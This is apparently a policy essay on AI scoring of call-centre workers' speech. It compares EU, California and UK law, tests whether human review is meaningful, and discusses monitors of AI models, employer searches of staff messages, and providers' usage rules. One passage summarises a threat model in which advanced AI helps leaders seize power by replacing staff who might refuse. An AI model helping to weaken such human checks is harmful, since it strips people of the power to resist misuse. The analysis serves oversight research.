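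Legislators weakened workers' access to evidence. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft entitled a worker to a copy of 12 months of her data, while the final law entitles her only to a description of it. They also removed workers' right to sue for damages. However, if an enforcement case establishes that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers because the employer has most of the records.

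The penalty is $500 per violation, and enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal costs. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Some aircraft, defence and national security work is similarly exempt.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it required notices even for harmless tools. SB 947 no longer requires employers to give notice before they use a system. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce still argued that the bill covered low-risk software, would lead to costly lawsuits over minor mistakes, and could discourage tools that reduce bias in decisions. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) raised similar objections about low-risk uses and costs. The narrower final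 law partly addresses these objections because it does not restrict coaching and routine scoring until they lead to discipline or dismissal.

That limit also leaves out many decisions about pay. A worker who misses a bonus because her average is 79 instead of 80 may not have been disciplined. Separate rules from California's privacy agency cover bonuses at larger businesses if software makes the decision without real human involvement. They start to apply to existing systems on 1 January 2027. To count as involved, a person has to know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

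### The UK's reliance on data protection

The UK has no specific ban on inferring workers' emotions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, warned in 2022 that emotion analysis technologies might not work "yet, or indeed ever". In its guidance on monitoring, the ICO tells employers to have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means of achieving it, inform workers and assess the risks before any high-risk monitoring. An employer that inferred emotions for no good reason could therefore break the law, but the ICO would have to judge each case.

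Employers can record business calls without everyone's consent for certain purposes, such as checking service standards, if they make reasonable efforts to tell the people who use the system that calls may be recorded. Data-protection law still applies to the recordings and to any scores based on them.

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations, which could previously make significant decisions by software alone only in limited circumstances, now have more freedom to do so unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them give their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful involvement" in it, so an employer can't avoid these duties by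 having a manager just click "approve".

Employment law adds some protection. A worker can challenge a dismissal as unfair if she has worked for her employer long enough, and accent bias in the system's scoring could amount to indirect race discrimination. But to prove discrimination, she would need evidence about her colleagues' scores, which her employer holds.

### US federal law on organising and recording

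No US federal law specifically bans emotion inference at work. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the most relevant protection for what workers say to each other. It gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and conditions and to organise, whether or not they have a union, but excludes supervisors, independent contractors and farm workers. Employers generally may not spy on organising, or give workers the impression that they are doing so.

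The National Labor Relations Act protects colleagues from punishment for comparing their pay in a team chat, but it doesn't guarantee them access to one. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, ruled in 2019 that employers can usually limit company email to work, as long as they don't single out union talk. A filter that blocked "union" and "pay raise" but allowed chat about football would be hard to defend.

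In an October 2022 memo, the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, proposed a stricter approach to electronic monitoring. An employer would be presumed to have broken the law if its monitoring as a whole tended to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could rebut that presumption by showing a need that outweighed the harm. The board never adopted the proposal, and an acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025.

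Other agencies withdrew guidance too. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that employers who buy worker scores from outside companies may have to follow credit-reporting law, which requires them to get a worker's permission and let her dispute errors. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website in January 2025. The statutes haven't changed, so workers can still bring claims, but they can no longer cite the agencies' interpretations for support.

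Federal wiretap law generally allows recording a call if one party consents, and employers usually get that consent from their own staff. California requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call, so an employer there also has to tell the customer.

Consent to monitoring has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman had agreed to let her employer monitor her sales calls, and a supervisor overheard a friend ask her about a job interview. The appeals court held that her consent didn't cover personal calls, except for as long as it took to find out whether a call was personal. When software records a whole shift, there is no supervisor to hang up on a personal call, so the employer has to offer an unmonitored line or set the software to stop recording such calls.

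### What makes human review meaningful

Many of these laws depend on human review, which means a check of the software's output by someone with the authority to overturn it. The reviewer also needs the relevant information, such as the recording and the scorecard, and enough time to examine it. She must be competent to recognise mistakes and able to disagree with the software without harming her pay or career.

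European courts have started to examine whether human reviewers play a real part in automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court considered Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but it hadn't shown what those staff knew or how they reached their decisions, and the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to software that scores employees' calls, if a manager nearly always follows the score.

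Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, suggests that this risk is real. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

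The size of the effect varies. A 2012 review of medical studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. These studies concern doctors, and call-centre managers may know less about a case or care less about the result.

People don't always defer to software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about suspected child abuse in a US county. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. This suggests that reviewers can catch mistakes if they have information the software lacks.

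There is less evidence about managers who review workers. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about staff, and 20 percent of those let it make final decisions without human input. A survey like this is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and it doesn't show how carefully the other managers checked the AI's results.

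Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to a reviewer who can't fix it. His argument is strong against reviews that are only a formality, but the child-abuse study suggests it is weaker where a reviewer handles a few serious cases with good evidence.

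### A manager who confirms 200 scores an hour

A Northgate manager who confirms 200 call scores an hour has 18 seconds for each. The average call lasts six minutes, so listening to all 200 would take her 20 hours. In 18 seconds, she could read only about 70 words of a 900-word transcript.

| Condition | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|
| Information | Only formally: the recordings may be on her system, but she can't open them |
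| Time | No |
| Competence | Perhaps, if she knows the scorecard and the software's usual mistakes |
| Authority | Perhaps, if she can change a score without permission |
| Freedom from penalty | No, if Northgate judges her on how many scores she confirms |

If she has to spend two minutes explaining each score she changes, she could confirm almost seven others in the same time. A manager with an hourly target would quickly learn to agree with the system's scores. Her work would therefore fail the test even if she were competent and had full authority.

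Northgate could fairly object that most scores have no consequences and don't need a full review. If only four of the 200 could lead to a warning or a lost bonus, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of those, which is enough time to hear the whole call and ask the worker about it. Northgate shouldn't then describe the other 196 scores as human-reviewed.

The share of scores she changes doesn't alone show whether her reviews work. She might change very few because the software is accurate or because she never looks. To test her reviews, Northgate could put 50 scores it knows are wrong into her queue over several months, without letting them count against anyone. If she corrected only five, her reviews would be catching about 10 percent of such mistakes.

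### One "low empathy" score under three laws

Priya tells a customer, "I can't reopen the account, you'll have to apply again." She says it kindly, and the customer thanks her. After the call, a language model reads the transcript, which doesn't show her tone, and marks the call "low empathy". The score goes to her manager. After three such scores in a month, he gives her a written warning without listening to any of the calls.

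| | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score itself banned? | Probably not, because it comes from text | Possibly, from January 2027 | No specific ban |
| What limits the warning? | GDPR now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | SB 947 from July 2027 | Data-protection and employment law |
| What can Priya ask for? | Her data, and human intervention if the decision was automated and significant | A description of her data, if the employer relied primarily on the score | Her data, and human intervention if the decision was automated and significant |

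In the EU, Northgate could defend the score on the grounds that the software used only a transcript and that "low empathy" may describe what Priya said rather than what she felt. Northgate would still need a legal basis under the GDPR and would have to tell her about the scoring. If her manager just followed the scores, she could argue that the warning was an automated decision. She would also have to show that the warning affected her significantly, which would be easier if it cost her a bonus or put her job at risk.

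In California, using a transcript wouldn't protect Northgate. The case would depend on whether "low empathy" is an inference about Priya's emotional state. Northgate would say that the model only checked for sympathetic phrases, so its instructions to the model would be important evidence. If Northgate had asked the model whether the worker "cared about the customer", its defence would be weak. Even if the scores were legal, from July 2027 the manager couldn't issue a warning based on them alone. He would have to corroborate them, and Priya should get a notice if he relied primarily on them.

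In the UK, Priya's best argument would be that the monitoring was unfair and that her manager had no meaningful involvement in the warning. She could ask for her data, which should include the recordings, and use them to challenge the warning. If Northgate later dismissed her, an employment tribunal could consider whether a reasonable employer would have listened to the calls first.

The recording would help Priya under all three laws, because it captures the kind tone that the transcript left out. Northgate couldn't easily fix the problem by having the software analyse tone too, since that would probably break the EU ban and could break California's. Her manager could listen to all three calls in about 18 minutes.

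## What AI oversight of people implies for AI governance

AI policy usually calls for people to oversee AI. Speech monitoring at work is often reversed oversight, in which an AI system watches and judges people. A check that works well on a model may not work well on a worker.

The comparison between monitoring Priya and monitoring a chatbot fails in two ways. The company can simply retrain or replace a chatbot that scores badly, but Priya has rent to pay and could lose her job over a bad score. She also has a right to organise and to some privacy, so the company needs to justify reading everything she types, which it doesn't need to do for a chatbot.

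The AI also isn't in charge of the employee. Northgate chose the software, wrote the scorecard and decided the consequences of a low score. A person who oversees an AI system is supposed to be able to stop it, but scoring software can't dismiss anyone unless an employer acts on its output or connects it to a system that does. Calling the software an "AI boss" draws attention away from the managers who could change it.

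Even so, the two kinds of oversight increasingly meet in the same workplace, and sometimes in the same product.

### One scorecard for people and AI agents

Many contact centres now use AI agents, programs that talk to customers themselves. Cisco sells software that scores these programs and human workers together, and in *Introducing Webex AI Quality Management (AI QM)* (2026) it promises "the same comprehensive insights and performance metrics" for both. Smith writes in *Building Trust in AI Agents* that the product evaluates every call, chat and email in near real time, and that both supervisors and workers get scores.

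It is unclear how many employers use this Cisco product. Smith gave a planned release date of early 2026. In June, Mitchell (2026) expected it by the end of that month in *Cisco Announces a Unified WEM Suite to Manage Human and AI Contact Center Agents*, while CX Today's *Cisco Launches AI WEM, AI Concierge, and Agent 360 at Cisco Live* gave the third quarter of 2027. A help page from Webex, Cisco's contact-centre brand, describes it as a paid add-on that customers can turn on.

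Another vendor, Calabrio, applies one standard to people and AI agents in its *Omni Agent Performance Scorecard Templates*, on points such as accuracy and compliance. Svizzero (2025) of Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, similarly suggests in *Quality score performance reviews for your AI agents* asking whether an AI agent was "helpful, empathetic, and on brand".

There is a good argument for a common standard. A customer who gets the wrong refund rule is equally badly off whether a person or a program told her. But a single average can mislead if the AI agent gets the easier calls. Suppose both handle 100 calls:

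| | Simple calls | Hard calls | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 80 calls, average 90 | 20 calls, average 60 | 84 |
| Priya | 10 calls, average 92 | 90 calls, average 70 | 72 |

Priya does better on both kinds of call and still has the lower average. Cisco's product, as Mitchell describes it, reduces this problem by comparing people and AI agents on each type of request, though calls of the same type can still differ in difficulty. The comparison matters to Priya's job because managers can use it to decide what to automate. They can also use the best workers' conversations to steer the AI agents, so Priya's good calls might help them take over more of her work.

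### Checking AI while an AI keeps score

Workers in these centres are also taking on the job of coaching AI agents, Mitchell reports. If Northgate asks Priya to correct its AI agent's replies and scores her with AI as well, it may weaken the check it wants from her. The argument has four steps:

1. A person who checks an AI system adds something only if she can disagree with it.
2. People whose pay or job depends on a score tend to do what raises the score.
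3. An AI system scores the checker, and agreeing with AI raises her score.
4. She therefore has a reason to approve outputs she would otherwise reject.

Research on oversight supports the first step. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough to judge it), self-control (she can stay attentive and act on what she sees) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). Even if Northgate gives Priya all the information and authority she needs, a badly designed score could undermine her motivation to do the job properly.

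The third step is the weakest, because a courtesy score may be unrelated to how often she overrules a program. But some products do record whether workers agree with the AI. A Zendesk dashboard shows the share of displayed AI suggestions that workers accepted, and managers can filter the reports by worker's name. Zendesk presents low use of the tools as a possible sign that staff need training. A product from the software company Kore.ai counts the suggestions that workers copied, sent or overrode, according to *Agent AI analytics overview*. In both products, workers see the suggestions during the conversation and managers see the counts afterwards.

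These features are not evidence that any employer punishes staff for overriding AI. The data can also help workers. For example, supervisors using Cisco's tool can turn off live prompts that experienced staff no longer need.

A score can discourage disagreement even if nobody intends it to. Suppose Priya reviews 1,000 replies by Northgate's AI agent, 50 of which are wrong. She catches 40 of the wrong replies and never rejects a correct one. The scoring software, built on a similar model, makes the same mistake as the agent in 30 of the 50 and detects the other 20 errors.

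If Priya catches the same proportion of each group, she correctly rejects 24 replies that the software classes as right, and each counts as a mark against her. She also misses 4 of the errors the software detects, which brings her total to 28. Approving all 1,000 replies unread would have given her only 20. If both kinds of mistake carry equal penalties, approving everything gives her a better score whenever the software shares more than half of the AI agent's errors, however many she catches.

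The 30 shared errors are invented, but language models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

A defender of scoring can reply that employers have to check overseers somehow, because the work wears people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills and attention needed to oversee it. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop looking closely at what they approve. They recommend rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue. An employer that measures nothing about its reviewers may not notice that they have stopped reading what they approve.

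This is a strong objection, and it narrows the conclusion. The problem is a score that rewards agreement with AI, whether a person or an AI system calculates it. A human manager who dislikes delays could create the same pressure. Northgate could instead score Priya on how many planted errors she catches, and it could test its managers' reviews the same way. An AI system could even do the counting, because the correct answers wouldn't depend on its judgment.

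Removing the score wouldn't be enough either. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students, at least five conversations a week, and wrote feedback on its behaviour. Nothing in the study suggests that an AI scored the tutors. They found the work mostly tolerable and felt they had enough freedom in how they did it, but they disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference.

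Faas and colleagues then changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them more contact with each other. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, with some reason, because the lecturer used their collected feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors at one university can't show how common this is, but their experience suggests that anyone who inspects human oversight should ask what happened to a reviewer's last few corrections.

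### The same disclosure for both kinds of monitor

AI developers that use software to block dangerous requests sometimes publish how often it also blocks harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that one such filter, from Anthropic, raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Customers can use that number to decide whether the added safety is worth the extra refusals.

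Workers rarely get an equivalent error rate. According to the Webex help page, employers can write their own evaluation forms and have AI score conversations against them, but the page gives no error rate. Smith says the product helps to "eliminate bias", but nobody can assess that claim without error rates for different groups of workers.

Any monitor makes mistakes. Outsiders can judge whether those mistakes are acceptable only if they know how often the monitor makes them and what it was looking for. There also needs to be a way to get mistakes corrected. This is true whether the monitor watches a model or a person, so a rule that requires disclosing this information for one should require it for the other.

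Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells customers that a block by the company's real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation". Priya could reasonably ask Northgate to tell her managers the same about a flag on one of her calls.

Vendors and banks can object that disclosure helps people cheat, which is a reason to withhold exact triggers but not error rates. If Daniel's bank published its word list, a trader with a tip to pass on would avoid those words. But the bank could say that 99 percent of its alerts turn out to be harmless without listing a single phrase. The objection is also weaker for scorecards than for fraud detection, because an employer normally wants staff to do what earns a high score, and a scorecard is a poor one if staff can raise their scores without serving customers better.

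Identical rules for workers and software are also hard to justify because an unfair mark against a worker takes more to correct. A developer can correct a mark against a model by testing the model again, but Priya needs the mark changed, any lost bonus repaid and the error removed from her file. She should be able to see her own records, while the public needs only the overall rates. The case for disclosure therefore applies to monitors of both workers and models, but workers have a claim to more disclosure than the comparison with models suggests.

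Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* argues for openness on the practical ground that disputes fall when both sides can see the evidence. The document is marketing, but its claim is consistent with what union representatives told Pannini and Benassi about call centres where workers could challenge their scores.

### When leaders can search everyone's messages

The argument about power concerns what staff can do when their leaders are in the wrong. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. Their main concern is replacement. Monitoring could weaken the same check among the people who keep their jobs:

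1. Leaders need staff to carry out harmful plans, and staff can refuse, object or report them.
2. Before doing so, people usually need to talk privately, for example to find out whether colleagues share their worries.
3. AI makes it cheap to search every message for signs of such talk.
4. If staff expect to be found, fewer will speak up, and leaders will meet less resistance.

OpenAI reportedly already uses AI to search staff messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers*, which relies on a report by The Information, the company's security team gives the tool a news story about internal matters. The tool searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, and suggests where the information came from and who had access to it. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the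 tool has identified anyone.

Suppose one person leaks a confidential safety report that 300 employees could open. Forty had opened it, and three of those had also written to a colleague that it worried them. Monitoring software could identify those three in minutes, but at least two of them had done nothing more than write about their concern.

AI companies are an important case because outsiders know little about their unreleased models. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to retaliate against people who used them.

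California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees who work on the most serious safety risks, and it doesn't extend to telling a journalist.

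Monitoring can weaken even a well-designed reporting channel. An anonymous form hides the sender's name, but access logs may show that only four people had read the document she describes. Software could also identify her while she is still asking a colleague whether to make a report, before a ban on retaliation applies. If her manager then moves her to another project and gives a different reason, she may struggle to prove that the move was retaliation.

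Companies can reasonably reply that AI developers hold secrets that criminals and foreign governments want to steal, and that a company can't investigate a theft without searching its own systems. Monitoring can also expose misconduct by leaders, as messages kept for regulators have done in finance. An order to hide a dangerous test result would leave a record too. Without such records, staff might have only their own word as evidence against their boss.

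Whether monitoring restrains leaders or protects them depends largely on who controls the searches. A security team that reports to the chief executive is unlikely to search the chief executive's messages for wrongdoing. A company could require independent approval before anyone searches a named employee's messages, log every search for outside auditors, and exempt communications with regulators from searches. These rules would still allow the company to investigate stolen model files.

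The last step of the argument is the least certain. Evidence on chilling effects makes it plausible that monitored staff hold back, but nobody has measured how many potential whistleblowers at AI companies do so. Staff can also talk in person or on their own phones, so monitoring is less effective at stopping a determined group than at stopping the first hesitant message between two people who don't yet know they agree.

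### The rules of the companies that supply the models

Many monitoring products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those companies' usage rules govern how employers use the products, in addition to the law. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's latest rules followed on 20 November.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace", except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic prohibits systems "used to infer emotions of a natural person", with similar exceptions, and doesn't limit the ban to workplaces. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on emotion but prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent".

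The table applies these rules to software that scores a worker's friendliness or empathy. Its answers are interpretations because none of the companies addresses these exact cases.

| What the software does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts "please" and "thank you" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed with consent | Allowed with consent |
| Checks a transcript for an apology | Probably allowed | Probably allowed with consent | Allowed with consent |
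| Judges whether the worker "cared about the customer" | Probably banned | Probably banned | No rule on emotion |
| Labels the worker irritated from her tone | Banned | Banned | No rule on emotion |

Many real scorecard items, such as "showed empathy", fall between the second and third rows, as they do under California's AB 1883. This ambiguity affects workers at Co-op Legal Services and Burger King, because the reported systems at both companies use OpenAI models.

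As written, the OpenAI and Anthropic bans on inferring emotions go further than the EU's because neither is limited to biometric data, so they would cover emotions that a model infers from a transcript. But OpenAI might apply its rule more narrowly, because the rule's wording resembles the AI Act's and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* leaves it to customers to obey that law.

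The consent rules are harder to apply. Anthropic prohibits tracking people's communications without their consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data", so the rule also covers scoring calls afterwards. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, concludes that a product that analyses identifiable employees' communications needs valid consent or another legal basis, while aggregate analysis is unproblematic. But Anthropic's examples for AI agents refer to monitoring "without notification or consent", which could mean that telling staff is enough. If workers can't freely refuse their employer, as European regulators believe, requiring consent would prohibit much more monitoring than requiring only notice. Google has its own consent rule but sells call-scoring software, so it presumably doesn't read the rule as a ban on the practice.

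All three companies also want a person involved in serious decisions. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment, and Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights. Anthropic's rule, the most detailed, lists evaluating a worker's performance as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the result must therefore "meaningfully review" it before it supports a decision, and the worker must be told that AI was involved. The rule exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. An employer could claim that daily scores are only internal analysis, even if a manager later adds them up to justify a warning.

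The companies mostly enforce these rules by monitoring their customers. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's access. Anthropic has a team that can warn a customer, slow its service, or suspend or close its account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how Google uses automated detection and human review to find violations, then notifies customers and may restrict those who violate the rules repeatedly. OpenAI and Google customers can appeal restrictions.

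A model provider may be able to see that Northgate asks the model whether Priya "cared about the customer", but not whether she agreed to the scoring or whether her manager listened to the call before he issued a warning. Priya is also in a poor position to complain. The appeals are for customers who lose access, and she may never find out whose rules apply to her, because Anthropic lets employers tell workers that AI was involved without naming the model.

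Employers can also avoid these rules by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor their use or cut them off. And AI developers can change their own rules or grant exceptions. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers.

Providers can still influence powerful customers. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described complaints from law-enforcement agencies that Anthropic's limits on surveillance were getting in their way. To help workers without investigating every employer, a provider could require vendors of scoring software to name the model, publish their criteria for when to infer emotion, and give workers an address for complaints.

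### The case for treating this as labour regulation

A sceptic could accept most of these criticisms of speech monitoring and still deny that it holds any lessons for AI governance. Employers chose the tools and benefit from them. Unions and regulators were already dealing with secret listening and unfair ratings in the 1980s. The remedies are familiar: notice, access to records, an appeal, protection from discrimination and the right to bargain. On this view, "reversed oversight" is an inflated term for bad performance reviews, and it could do harm by moving the problem from labour inspectors, who understand workplaces, to AI regulators, who mostly lack that knowledge.

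If software in an ordinary call centre misjudges a worker's empathy and she loses a bonus, employment and data-protection law are better places to start than a policy on frontier models. Most of the argument for disclosure also belongs in those areas of law. The comparison with AI safety may help persuade a legislator, but the worker's claim to see her own records would be just as strong if a human supervisor had scored her.

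Labour law is less suited to preventing harm to people outside the employment relationship. Suppose a hospital scores nurses on how often they accept an AI system's advice, and the nurses stop questioning it. They may have good pay, full access to their scores and no complaint, while patients get worse care. A fair employment contract wouldn't protect those patients, and it wouldn't protect the public if staff at an AI company stopped reporting dangerous results because the company searched their messages.

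Regulators could deal with this without a new body of law. When inspectors check whether people really oversee a high-risk AI system, they could ask how the employer scores those people, how often they overrule the system, and what happened to the last ten who did. Governments that protect whistleblowers at AI companies could also limit how those companies search staff messages to identify whistleblowers.
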